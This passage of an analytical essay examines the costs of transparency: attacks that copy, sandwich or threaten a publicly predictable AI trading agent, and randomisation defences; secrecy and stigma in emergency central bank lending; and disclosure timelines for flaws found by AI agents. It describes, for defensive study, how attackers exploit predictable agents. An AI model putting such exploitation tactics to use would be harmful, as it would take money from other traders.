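Fábrega and colleagues define the *cost of transparency* as the profit an agent would make with a secret strategy minus its profit with the same strategy in public. In their simplest model, the agent chooses one order, and an attacker who knows the order decides what to buy before it and sell after it. The cost of transparency is zero in this model because the agent can set its price limit barely above the current price, for example at $10.01 when the price is $10. If the attacker buys 50 tokens first, the price rises past the limit and the agent's order fails. The attacker can then only sell the tokens back for what it paid, so it has no reason to try. This defence works perfectly because nobody else trades in the model. In a busy market, other people's purchases would often push the price past such a tight limit, and the agent would miss trades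 it wanted.

The result changes when the two sides meet repeatedly. The attacker can threaten to block every future trade by pushing the price past the agent's limit, unless the agent loosens the limit and lets the attacker take a share. Fábrega and colleagues simplify this into an *ultimatum game*. In each round, the agent offers the attacker *e* out of a possible gain of *s*. If the attacker accepts, it collects *e* and the agent keeps *s* − *e*. If the attacker refuses, the agent gets nothing and the attacker pays a cost proportional to √*e*, because breaching a looser limit takes more money. Fábrega and colleagues prove that the attacker can secure some positive share *e*\* in every round by threatening to refuse forever after a lower offer.

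The paper does not calculate this share, but it could be large. Suppose each round is worth $100 and the agent values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. If the agent refuses to share, it might keep $100 once before the attacker shuts it out. If it pays the attacker *e*\* every round, its earnings are worth 10 × (100 − *e*\*) dollars today, so paying is better whenever the attacker demands less than $90.

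The attacker would not want to carry out the threat, because once the agent has made a low offer, accepting it earns something and refusing it costs money. Fábrega and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the attacker has made a binding commitment in advance, perhaps through a program on the blockchain that the attacker cannot alter.

But the agent can commit in the same way. If its published code sets a tight limit that nobody can change, threats cannot loosen it, and an attacker who carries one out only loses money. The outcome depends on who can commit first, and the theorem assumes the attacker can. In practice, an operator who can rewrite the agent's code at any time is easier to threaten than one who cannot.

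The model also treats all attackers as a single actor. With many attackers, whoever pays to block the agent bears the whole cost, while the others can exploit any looser limit that results. Paying off one attacker also does not stop the rest. The assumption fits Ethereum's private routes, where one operator was behind the persistent attacks, better than the public queue, which had 195 bots.

On the other hand, blocking may be cheaper than the model's estimate, which counts all the money the attacker puts into the pool as a cost. In the example pool, raising the price from $10 to $11 takes $488, but the attacker receives 46.5 tokens in return. If nobody else trades, the attacker can sell them back for $488 and lose only the fees. If other traders bring the price back to $10 first, the attacker loses about $23. A patient attacker could afford to lose that much many times if the agent's trades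 were valuable enough.

Whether anyone would make this threat is unknown. Fábrega and colleagues say no truly transparent CoinAlg exists yet, so there are no real cases to examine.

### Losses in the Uniswap simulation

Copying and sandwiching require no threats. Fábrega and colleagues simulated both using data from June 2024 to July 2025 from Uniswap, an exchange built on automated market makers. The data covered two pools, one where traders exchanged ether for USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and another where they exchanged ether for PEPE, a much more volatile token.

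The simulated agent knew future prices perfectly. At each scheduled time, it bought or sold until the market reached the price it foresaw for its next scheduled trade, or until its money ran out. It sent its orders privately, so the attacker had to predict them. The attacker reduced the agent's profit in all 3,072 tested combinations of starting balances, trading times and other conditions. The following results come from the ether–USDC pool.

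| What the attacker knew | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The full strategy | Made the same trade one block earlier | Attacker took nearly all the profit |
| The full strategy | Sandwiched each trade | Agent's profit fell by 27.6% |
| The strategy, but not the trading times | Traded early and waited for the agent | Attacker still made a substantial profit |
| Only the direction, ten blocks ahead | Sandwiched, guessing that each trade would move the price by 1% | Agent's profit fell by 17.8% |

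The last attacker knew only the direction of the agent's trade, not its size or whether it would happen, and lost money on a number of attempts. It still did almost two-thirds as much damage as sandwiching with the full strategy. An operator who publishes only "the agent will buy ether next" may therefore give away most of what an attacker can use, even while withholding most of the detail.

Both percentages come from single runs, so they are illustrations rather than averages. The copying result depends heavily on the agent's perfect foresight, because anyone who copied a real agent would copy its mistakes too. The sandwiching result depends on it less, because the attacker profits from the price movement that the agent causes. The simulation may leave out some of the damage, because it corrected prices in a way that prevented the attacker's closing trades from hurting the agent.

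The attacker did not attack the agent when its trades were too small, relative to the liquidity pool, for an attack to cover its fees. An overseer can use this to examine an operator's claim that publishing a strategy would invite sandwich attacks. The claim is weak if the agent's typical order barely moves the price, though the operator may still have a good commercial reason to fear that others will copy the strategy.

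### What completed trades reveal

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that agents tend to act consistently and repeat themselves at scale, which can make them a recurring source of profit for attackers. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, explain how this could happen to an agent that exploits price differences between blockchains. (MEV stands for *maximal extractable value*, the profit available from controlling the order of transactions.)

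A trading agent might check prices at fixed intervals, trade whenever the difference between them exceeds a threshold, and use a formula to choose the amount. All its trades and the prices it responded to are public. After enough trades, an observer can estimate the interval, threshold and formula, then predict the next trade from current prices. Human traders are harder to predict because their timing and amounts vary more.

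Heimbach and colleagues found a bot sandwiching trades on Base, a blockchain where outsiders cannot normally see pending orders. In early 2025, three accounts were selling similar amounts of ether about every two minutes, for a different token each time, and made more than 230 such trades. The bot bought each token one or two blocks before they did and sold it one or two blocks after. In one cycle, the bot spent 0.000688 ether, the victim spent 0.0758, and the bot received 0.000726 back, a gain of 5.5% within three blocks. The case shows that an attacker can sandwich a trader purely by prediction, though this bot grossed only about $206 from 239 attacks.

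Transfers between blockchains can make prediction even easier. If an agent buys a token on one blockchain to sell on another, its transfer is visible before the token arrives. Ye and colleagues cite an average of 242 seconds for trades that involve a transfer, compared with 9 seconds for traders who already hold what they need on both blockchains. In that time, an observer can use the transfer, though it is a completed transaction, just as they would use a pending order, selling the token on the second blockchain before the agent does and pushing its price down.

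Dividing the trades among several accounts only partly hides who is making them. Heimbach and colleagues linked the seven Ethereum bots to one operator through similarities in their code and the accounts that had set them up. On Tron, another blockchain, they connected nine attackers' accounts partly because all nine had received their first money from the same source. Other people can use the same methods to follow an agent.

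Unlike Japan's finance ministry, an agent's operator cannot delay or aggregate the public record, because the blockchain publishes each trade within seconds. But the operator can make the trades less informative.

### Randomising trades

Ye and colleagues suggest that an agent should randomly vary the time and size of its trades. This noise hides the agent's rule for responding to public prices, whereas the insider in the 2001 model of published trades added noise to hide private information.

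An agent loses little money by slightly varying the size of its trades. In one model, the loss grows with the square of the variation, so doubling the variation quadruples the loss. Varying the timing is riskier for an agent that trades on price differences, because a difference may disappear while the agent waits.

One test of this idea used a simulated agent that traded about every ten periods and chose among several routes between blockchains. The test increased the randomness of the agent's timing, trade size and route on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated attacker saw the agent's last 20 trades, predicted the time of the next one from the median gap between them, and guessed that the agent would take its most common route.

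| Level of randomness | Time predicted correctly | Route predicted correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 31.6% | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that moderate randomness, between about 0.4 and 0.6, cuts the agent's exposure by more than half and reduces its profit only modestly. The table supports the reduction in exposure at 0.6, where the share of fully correct predictions is 71% lower than with no randomness, but not at 0.4, where it is 46% lower. The attacker's rules were very simple, and a more sophisticated attacker might find patterns that they miss.

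An agent can still lose money when an attacker wrongly predicts the time of its trade. In the Uniswap simulation, the agent that hid its trading times did so by trading at random moments, about twice a day on average. The attacker knew what the agent was likely to trade, so it took a position early and waited. Waiting exposed the attacker to price changes, but it still made a good profit on average. Random timing is therefore a better defence for an agent whose strategy is secret, or whose opportunities disappear quickly, than for one that everyone knows will buy ether sometime today.

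Randomness can also help investors who worry about insiders. Fábrega and colleagues propose a *randomising wrapper*. A secret strategy first assigns probabilities to the trades it considers acceptable. A separate program with public code then picks one at random inside protected hardware that hides the choice even from the operator. Investors can check that the choice is fair without seeing the strategy. The insider still knows the probabilities, though, so the wrapper gives little protection if almost every acceptable trade is a purchase of the same token. It also may not pick the most profitable trade. Fábrega and colleagues did not measure how much it would save, and Allen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The CoinAlg Bind*, still list how to limit insiders without reducing profits as an open question.

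*The CoinAlg Bind* also proposes rewarding anyone who can prove that information about the agent's trades is leaking. To do so, the claimant predicts a detail of each trade before it happens. If the wrapper decides by a fair coin toss whether to trade in the morning or the afternoon, for example, someone without inside information would get 20 predictions in a row right only about once in a million attempts. An overseer could use the same test without learning the strategy. The test works only for details that the wrapper chooses at random, since anyone might correctly predict that an agent will buy ether again if it has done so every day for a month.

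## Emergency loans to banks that depositors might learn about

People who read a trader's log usually want to profit from it, while depositors who learn that their bank has taken an emergency loan mostly just want their money back. If enough depositors ask for their money at the same time, they can undo the good the loan did.

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. Even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once, so depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first. A central bank can stop such a *run* by lending the bank cash against its mortgages and other assets that are hard to sell quickly. But healthy banks can usually borrow from each other, so depositors who hear that their bank went to the central bank may conclude that nobody else would lend to it.

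An invented example shows how this can reinforce itself. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 banks are weak, and 30 of the weak banks and 170 sound ones borrow from the central bank. A borrower then has a 15% chance of being weak, compared with 5% for banks overall. If 150 of the sound borrowers find money elsewhere to avoid suspicion, only 20 of the remaining 50 borrowers are sound, and the chance rises to 60%. The remaining sound banks then have an even stronger reason to borrow elsewhere. Economists call this reluctance to borrow from the central bank *stigma*.

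An AI agent managing a rescue fund for banks would face the same problem. The analogy is weaker for agents helping organisations whose customers cannot all leave within hours.

### The lists of 1932

In February 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a US government lender, began making confidential loans to banks. In August the Clerk of the House of Representatives began publishing partial lists of the borrowers on his own initiative. *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) compared listed banks with banks left off the lists and found that depositors withdrew more from the listed ones. The banks had neither expected the lists nor chosen to be on them, so this comparison is better evidence than one that relies on banks choosing to disclose their loans. It could still mislead if the listed banks were weaker to begin with.

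An earlier version of the study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), also reports that the stigma faded for banks on the earlier lists once later lists named other banks. Depositors may have become less alarmed as they learned that more banks had borrowed.

The lists also changed which banks asked the RFC for help. The Federal Reserve was running a nearly identical lending programme that stayed confidential. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that after the leak only weaker banks, with smaller reserves of cash and easily sold assets, used the RFC programme, while stronger banks went to the Federal Reserve. This is the sorting in the invented example, and it would have made an RFC loan a worse sign about a bank's health than before. Before the lists appeared, RFC loans had reduced bank closures. They became less effective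 afterwards, though the wider banking panic also deepened that winter.

Anbil concludes that stigma would fall if the lender never revealed its borrowers. But the evidence comes from names published within months of the loans, during the worst banking crisis in American history. Names published years later might do much less harm.

### What banks paid to avoid the Federal Reserve

The Fed's *discount window* makes short loans to banks, often overnight, against collateral. Banks borrowed little from it when lending between banks froze in 2007, so in December the Fed added the Term Auction Facility. It lent to banks for longer periods at rates set by auction. Many banks bid on a scheduled date, so taking part did not suggest that a bank needed cash that night.

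A bank that could borrow at the window's posted rate had little reason to pay more elsewhere unless it wanted to avoid the window. *Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) used the auctions and other sources of funding to measure how much more banks would pay. The premium was about 0.44 percentage points, and it rose to 1.26 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. On a one-month loan of $1 billion, that is about $370,000 before the failure and $1.05 million after. For some banks, the extra cost equaled 0.32 percentage points of their annual pre-tax return on assets, or $32 million for a bank with assets of $10 billion.

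Stigma persisted after the crisis. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) examined individual overnight loans between banks from 2014 to 2024 and counted those that cost more than borrowing from the window. The count is a minimum because it misses banks that avoid the window out of stigma but find a cheaper loan elsewhere. Signs of stigma appeared eight months before the American bank failures of March 2023 and had not faded much a year after them. In the year after First Republic Bank failed that May, small American banks borrowed about $1.3 billion a day at 0.13 percentage points above the window's rate. The paper puts the extra interest at nearly $500 million, but this seems to treat an annual rate as if banks paid it every day. A premium of 0.13% a year on $1.3 billion comes to about $1.7 million.

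Lack of collateral does not explain most of this borrowing. Banks that borrowed elsewhere at rates above the window's during the turmoil of March 2023 could, on average, have borrowed three-quarters of that money at the window, using collateral they had already placed there. The fear also seems to have been partly mistaken, since banks that used the window in those ten years were less likely to fail than a typical bank.

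The legal scholar Hal Scott is more sceptical. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he argues that banks may avoid the window because other lenders offer better terms, and he questions whether their reluctance makes runs more likely. Better terms elsewhere can't easily explain why banks paid premiums to avoid the window. Whether their reluctance makes runs more likely is harder to answer, because a bank that pays an extra 0.13% elsewhere still gets its money. Stigma becomes dangerous when a bank's other lenders stop lending and it still delays going to the window, and the premiums do not show how often that happens.

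### The Bank of England's secret loans

In September 2007 the Bank of England agreed to lend to Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and planned to announce the loan itself. But journalists reported it first, and customers queued outside the branches to withdraw their savings.

A year later, the Bank of England chose to keep its emergency loans secret. On Saturday 27 September 2008, HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, told the chairman of Lloyds, which had agreed to buy it, that it might not be able to open on Monday. It did open, but from 1 October it needed emergency loans from the Bank. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) began borrowing on 7 October. Plenderleith (2012), in *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, reports that the two banks' combined debt from these loans peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October. RBS repaid its loans in December and HBOS in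 January 2009.

The form of the loans helped to hide them. The Bank of England lent the two banks government bills, which they could exchange for cash, and took mortgages and other loans as security. It was already lending such bills to many banks under a public scheme, so traders could not tell which bills came from the secret loans. Unlike a cash loan, the bills also did not appear on the Bank's weekly balance sheet. When the Bank's financial year ended in February, no loans that its annual report would have had to reveal were still outstanding.

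| Who | When they learned of the loans |
|---|---|
| The chancellor and a committee of the Bank's board | At the time |
| The directors of Lloyds | Before their shareholders voted on buying HBOS |
| The Bank's external auditors | February 2009 |
| The audit committee of the Bank's board | May 2009 |
| The rest of the Bank's board, Lloyds' shareholders and the public | 24 November 2009 |

Some members of the committee that sets British interest rates did not know about the loans either. On 8 October they joined in cutting the rate by half a percentage point, and the committee cut it by another four points over its next five meetings. Plenderleith thought it unclear whether knowing about the loans would have changed these decisions. The government had announced a rescue of the whole banking system on 8 October, so the members already knew the situation was severe.

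Parliament lost the chance to question a very large commitment of public money. The Treasury had promised to cover the Bank's losses on any lending beyond the level reached on 13 October. According to the National Audit Office (2009), this guarantee covered up to £18 billion. When such a promise has to stay secret, the chancellor by convention tells the chairs of two parliamentary committees, but this time the chancellor told neither. The Treasury Committee understood the wish for secrecy but found that the Treasury had broken its own guidelines, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010). The committee thought officials had been too influenced by the assumption that they would have to tell the chairs in writing, when they could have done so in person.

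Lloyds' shareholders voted on the purchase of HBOS on 19 November 2008, six days after HBOS's emergency borrowing peaked at £25.4 billion. The 289-page shareholder circular on the purchase described how HBOS had managed its cash through periods of stress, but left out the emergency loans and a separate £10 billion facility that Lloyds had given HBOS. The shareholders approved the purchase with 96% of the votes cast.

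About 5,800 shareholders later sued five Lloyds directors for some £385 million. According to the judge's summary, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (2019), the circular should have revealed both arrangements. The judge still dismissed the claims, reasoning that disclosure would not have changed the result of the vote, because about 1.4 billion votes would have had to switch sides and big investors generally followed the board's recommendation.

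### Would publicity have caused a run?

The Bank of England kept its loans to HBOS and RBS secret for almost 14 months, and neither bank collapsed. Plenderleith considers it very probable that HBOS would have had to close within days without the loans, but says nobody can separate their effect from that of the government's other measures, which included new capital for both banks and guarantees for bank borrowing. It is even harder to tell whether HBOS and RBS survived because of the secrecy, since the Bank could have made the same loans openly.

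Plenderleith judged that secrecy was right, and reports that none of the people interviewed for the review, many of whom had taken part in the decisions, disagreed. The judge in the Lloyds case thought that disclosing the loans in the circular would probably not have brought HBOS down. Expert witnesses on both sides put the largest likely fall in its share price at 15%. The judge did not regard Northern Rock as a good guide, because by November everyone knew that HBOS was in difficulty, a buyer was waiting, and the authorities had made clear that they would support the banks. When newspapers reported Lloyds' £10 billion facility soon after the circular came out, neither bank's share price moved much. That leak was a milder test than news of the central bank's loans would have been, and lenders can withdraw their money from a bank even while its share price is steady.

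Both judgements may be correct, because they concern different weeks. On 1 October the government had not yet announced its rescue, and a leak about HBOS might have been disastrous. The rescue was in place by the time of the circular. The sensitive period may therefore have lasted weeks rather than 14 months.

The Bank considered disclosing the loans in September and October 2009 and decided both times that it was still too risky. It disclosed them in November, partly because the National Audit Office was about to release its own report. Markets hardly reacted. Plenderleith takes this as support for the Bank's timing, but it shows only that November was late enough, since markets might have been just as calm if the Bank had disclosed the loans in the spring.

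### The court case over borrowers' names

In the spring of 2008, while the crisis was still under way, the news organisation Bloomberg used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Fed for each borrower's name and the size and dates of each loan. The Fed had traditionally published only totals for each programme and for each of its 12 regional districts. It found about 231 pages of relevant records but refused to release them, arguing that publicity would harm the borrowers and discourage banks from seeking help in a crisis.

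Bloomberg sued and won. The main question on appeal was whether the records fell under an exemption for confidential business information that the government obtains from others. Jacobs (2010), in *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, wrote for the court that they did not, because a loan is the Fed's own act and so the Fed had not obtained the information from the banks. The Fed also argued that releasing the records would make its lending less effective. Jacobs called the arguments about harm "plausible, and forcefully made" but rejected this reason too, because an agency could then withhold whatever it thought harmful to disclose. If the Fed wanted such an exemption, he wrote, it should ask Congress. An operator who wants to keep an AI agent's log secret so that the agent stays effective is also asking to be trusted to decide which disclosures would be harmful.

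An association of banks took the case to the Supreme Court, which refused on 21 March 2011 to block the release, as UPI (2011) reported. By then Congress had written a compromise into the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2010) describes it. The Fed must publish the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and details of the collateral for each discount window loan by the end of the eighth quarter after the one in which it made the loan, so the deadline falls 24 to 27 months after the loan. For a loan made on 10 March 2023, it was 31 March 2025. The record is confidential until it is published, even if someone requests it as Bloomberg did, though the Fed's chair can release it earlier if that would serve the public and not harm the lending programme. For a special emergency programme, the Fed must publish the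 details one year after its authority to run the programme ends.

The delay protects a bank from an immediate run, but perhaps not from embarrassment. Fischer (2016), then vice chair of the Fed, warned in *Discount Window Stigma* that some of the act's reporting requirements might make stigma worse. Bank managers may fear that newspapers will call the loan a bailout when it is disclosed two years later. Armantier and colleagues found that stigma persisted after 2010, which is consistent with this worry. But stigma was already common before the act, so their finding does not show that the two-year rule made any difference.

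### Guessing the borrower from a total

The Fed's totals had to conceal which banks borrowed, not just when, as Japan's monthly totals did for its yen purchases. That is harder when there are few borrowers. Between April 2014 and early March 2020, only about one bank had a discount window loan on an average day, according to Armantier and colleagues' data, so a weekly total for one district must often have been the size of a single bank's loan.

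Readers still had to work out which bank had borrowed. Suppose reported lending in a district jumps to $5 billion after months of almost none, and only two banks there have enough collateral to borrow that much. If newspapers have reported that one of them is losing deposits, readers have good reason to suspect that bank. But they may be wrong, and the published total can then start a run on a bank that borrowed nothing.

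In March 2020 the Fed stopped reporting discount window lending by district and began publishing one national figure each week. In the turmoil of 2023, that figure revealed far less than district figures would have. From 9 March to the end of May, about 63 institutions had loans on an average day, totaling $54.8 billion. The total showed that banks were under strain but did not identify any of them.

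Outsiders had other sources, however. First Republic told its investors that it was borrowing from the Fed, and it failed on 1 May with loans from the Fed still outstanding (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The bank was already in serious trouble, so we can infer little from its failure about whether disclosing the loans made things worse. In 2025 the Fed published data on the individual loans, which Huther (2025) used in *Takeaways from the data release of borrowing from the Fed* to analyse who had borrowed, how much and for how long.

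### Proposals to change the window

Stigma depends on which banks borrow as well as on who finds out, so some reformers want a larger number of sound banks to use the window. In March 2020 the eight largest American banks announced that they had all borrowed from it, to encourage others to do the same. *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a proposal to require banks to take out test loans, every quarter for those with more than $100 billion in assets. In the example with 1,000 banks, if all of them borrowed, a borrower's chance of being weak would fall back to 5%, and depositors would learn nothing from seeing its name. But readers of the published records could distinguish a small, scheduled test loan from a large loan taken out during a panic.

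Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blames stigma on both disclosure and the cost of borrowing. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform* reports that she wants "fundamental reform", including simpler rules that are uniform across the Fed's regional banks. The House of Representatives passed a separate bill on the discount window in February 2026. The two-year publication rule still applied in March 2026, when Armantier and colleagues revised their study. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation A* (2026), a rule proposed that May, concerns only whether holders of a new type of payment account could borrow, and would leave the existing discount window programmes unchanged.

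### The argument for keeping the names secret

Gorton and Ordoñez (2020), in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy*, give a theoretical reason to hide the borrowers' names even from depositors who want to know them. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20 of 100 banks hold bad assets, depositors can't tell which, and they will leave any bank they think has more than a 15% chance of being one of them. Each bank's chance is 20%, so every bank faces a run. If the central bank secretly lends government bonds to ten of the bad banks in exchange for their assets, the chance that any given bank still holds bad assets falls to 10%, and depositors stay everywhere. If depositors knew the ten names, they would expect those banks to get the bad assets back when the loans ended, and would leave. Bad banks that foresaw this would not borrow, and the chance would return to 20% for every bank.

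Stigma is useful in Gorton and Ordoñez's model because it gives banks a reason to keep their borrowing secret. The central bank limits how many banks apply by adjusting the *haircut*, the gap between the value of a bank's collateral and the amount it can borrow. If the central bank lends $70 instead of $90 against $100 of assets, fewer banks will want the loan.

Critics reply that secrecy also protects bad banks and bad lending. Ordoñez accepts part of this, telling the American Economic Association that banks might take bigger risks, and politicians might press for more discretionary use of public money, if they knew nobody would ever find out. Ordoñez would deal with those incentives directly rather than publish the banks' names. Plenderleith regards the stigma of emergency loans as a useful safeguard because it discourages banks from relying on them. However, a loan that stayed secret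 forever would carry little stigma with the public.

Secrecy can also shift losses onto people who don't know about the loan. The Bank of England took more than £100 billion of collateral from HBOS and RBS. If either bank had failed, the Bank of England would have recovered its money from that bank's collateral first, leaving less for other creditors. Some of those creditors might have withdrawn their money had they known about the loan.

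Gorton and Ordoñez's argument is about depositors, so it gives no reason to hide the loans from people who oversee the lender and can keep a secret. The British authorities changed their procedure accordingly after 2009. When the Treasury guarantees an emergency loan, the chancellor now tells the chairs of the two parliamentary committees in person. The chancellor and the Bank's governor then discuss every three months whether it is safe to tell the public.

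## AI agents that find and repair software flaws

A software company that repairs a flaw has to send the repair to all its users, so it can't keep the repair secret for months as a central bank can with an emergency loan. Attackers can get the repair too, use the changed code to find the flaw, and exploit it against people who have not installed the repair.

Google's browser Chrome is particularly exposed because its underlying code is public. Amy Ressler of Google's Chrome security team, quoted in SC Media, warned that attackers could study repairs in the public code and target users who had not yet received them. Keeping code secret gives only partial protection, because attackers also analyse finished programs. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, regards a public repair to source code as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if the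 repair is not labelled as a security repair.

The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a software repair, or *patch*, and its installation. Users and attackers both respond strategically during this time. The company must publish the patch so that users can install it and strengthen the intervention, but doing so risks letting attackers weaken the intervention by exploiting what the patch reveals. AI agents now find and repair many flaws themselves, so this case is direct evidence about agents.

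### From private report to publication

Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software before making it public. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero writes that the maintainers then usually confirm the report, write a repair and test it. Partners such as mobile networks may have to approve the update. Users then install it, and some must restart their devices before it takes effect. Silvanovich finds that testing and delivery usually delay urgent repairs the most. A badly tested update can stop a phone from working or receiving another update, so companies often release updates gradually.

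The finder publishes the details at the end, or when a deadline expires. Project Zero's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting software makers choose the date. Many repairs had taken over six months, and some flaws were never repaired. From 2021 the team gave makers 90 days. If a maker released a repair in that time, the team published the details 30 days after the release, so that users could install the repair first. Under this "90 + 30" rule, if a maker repaired a flaw on day 83, Project Zero would publish it on day 113. It published unrepaired flaws on day 90, unless the maker promised a repair within 14 more days. Of the 2,131 flaws covered by the deadline as of July 2025, makers had repaired 95.5% before Project Zero published them.

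### What Google and Anthropic have found, repaired and withheld

In 2025 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and withheld the details under the usual procedure, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Another agent, CodeMender, writes repairs, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported contributing 72 of them to open-source projects in six months.

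Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes an agent that searched Chrome's code and found a flaw more than 13 years old. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google's agents did not find all of these bugs, since outside researchers also sent in far more reports that year. In a release note for version 152, Google (2026) reserved the right to restrict details of a flaw until most users had the repair, and for longer if other projects shared the flaw. Flaws caught before they reach users need no such restrictions. Big Sleep and CodeMender stopped more than 20 of these in one month, according to a post on the Android Enterprise Community site.

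Anthropic uses its Claude models to search other people's open-source software for flaws and publishes totals on a public dashboard. It gave these figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

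The stages are not strictly sequential, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. The repaired share then doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Anyone with an agent's complete log could find all of these unrepaired flaws, which is a reason to protect the log as well as delay its publication.

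AI agents can now find software flaws faster than people can handle them. When Claude found its first flaw in the browser Firefox, three researchers validated it before reporting it with a proposed repair. Anthropic says that by the time they submitted the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, asked for the rest in bulk and later fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing a newer Claude model. A volunteer who maintains a small project alone cannot work at that pace.

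Outsiders have found Anthropic's totals hard to assess. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was withholding details and saying "trust us". VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that ten findings remained unpublished past Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged in November that serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadlines and gave maintainers another 30 days.

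### Commitments to secret findings

Anthropic publishes cryptographic commitments to undisclosed findings. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry has a short code computed from the details of one finding, including the project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. If anyone altered these details, the code would no longer match. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that when Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can recompute the code from the published file and compare it with the ledger.

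A match proves that Anthropic had those exact details when it published the code, so it cannot have raised the severity afterwards to make its agent look better. An outsider needs a dated copy of the ledger to establish when Anthropic published the code, because the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the code.

A match does not prove that the flaw is real, that Anthropic told the maintainer promptly, or that the ledger is complete. Anthropic lists only findings it has reported or plans to report, and Claude had produced five times as many candidates as the ledger had entries.

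Withdrawn entries leave another gap, because if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the code, the date and the withdrawal. The reason can be innocent, for example when a finding duplicates a known flaw or when someone edits the details, which creates a new entry. But a less scrupulous company could commit to two versions of the same finding, with different severity ratings, and later withdraw the one that looked worse. An overseer could check for this by asking to see the text behind a sample of the withdrawn entries.

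### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced the existence of each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) introduced the policy as a trial and promised to leave out technical details and anything else that would materially help others find the flaw. The trial also covers Big Sleep's reports.

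The notices are mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. If a chipmaker repairs a driver, for example, each phone maker that uses the chip has to include the repair in its own update before its customers are protected. A phone maker that knows a repair is coming can ask for it and reserve time for testing.

In a forum discussion of the policy, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a commenter called woodruffw objected that a notice could help attackers recognise the repair. A small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could plausibly concern security, so someone who knows that one of them repairs a reported flaw has few changes to check. Willis had argued that nobody is surprised that complex software has flaws. That is a good answer for a product like Windows, whose developers make many changes, but a weaker one for small, stable projects.

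Other programmes withhold different facts. Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories*, which listed 719 unpublished flaws, names the maker and the severity but not the product. Anthropic shows the severity of a reported flaw but hides the maker and the project until the disclosure period ends. This protects small projects from the problem woodruffw described, but a company that depends on one of them gets no warning.

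### How quickly attackers and users act

Google has been shortening the part of the patch gap it controls. Google (2022) reported that the time between a repair appearing in Chrome's public code and reaching users had fallen from 35 days to an average of 18. It later moved to weekly security updates, and in July 2026 it was trying two a week.

Attackers have also become faster. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI models have cut the time needed to exploit a repaired flaw so much that zero is a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* also reports that the time is shrinking. Both sources come from organisations that see many flaws at first hand, but neither gives measurements over time, so the evidence that the time is shrinking is stronger than the evidence for how much it has shrunk.

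A security specialist quoted by SC Media saw about half of Android users update Chrome within 24 hours of one release. The others had turned off automatic updates or had devices that might be too old for the new version. On computers, users must restart Chrome to finish updating, and many put it off. Google is developing a way to update parts of Chrome without a full restart. Organisations also have many repairs to install. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in its October 2026 release (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

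Software makers can sometimes protect users before a repair is ready. In 2019 Apple temporarily switched off FaceTime group calls from its own servers after a serious flaw came to light. Makers can test such a switch in advance, and it takes effect much faster than an update.

### The deadlines change

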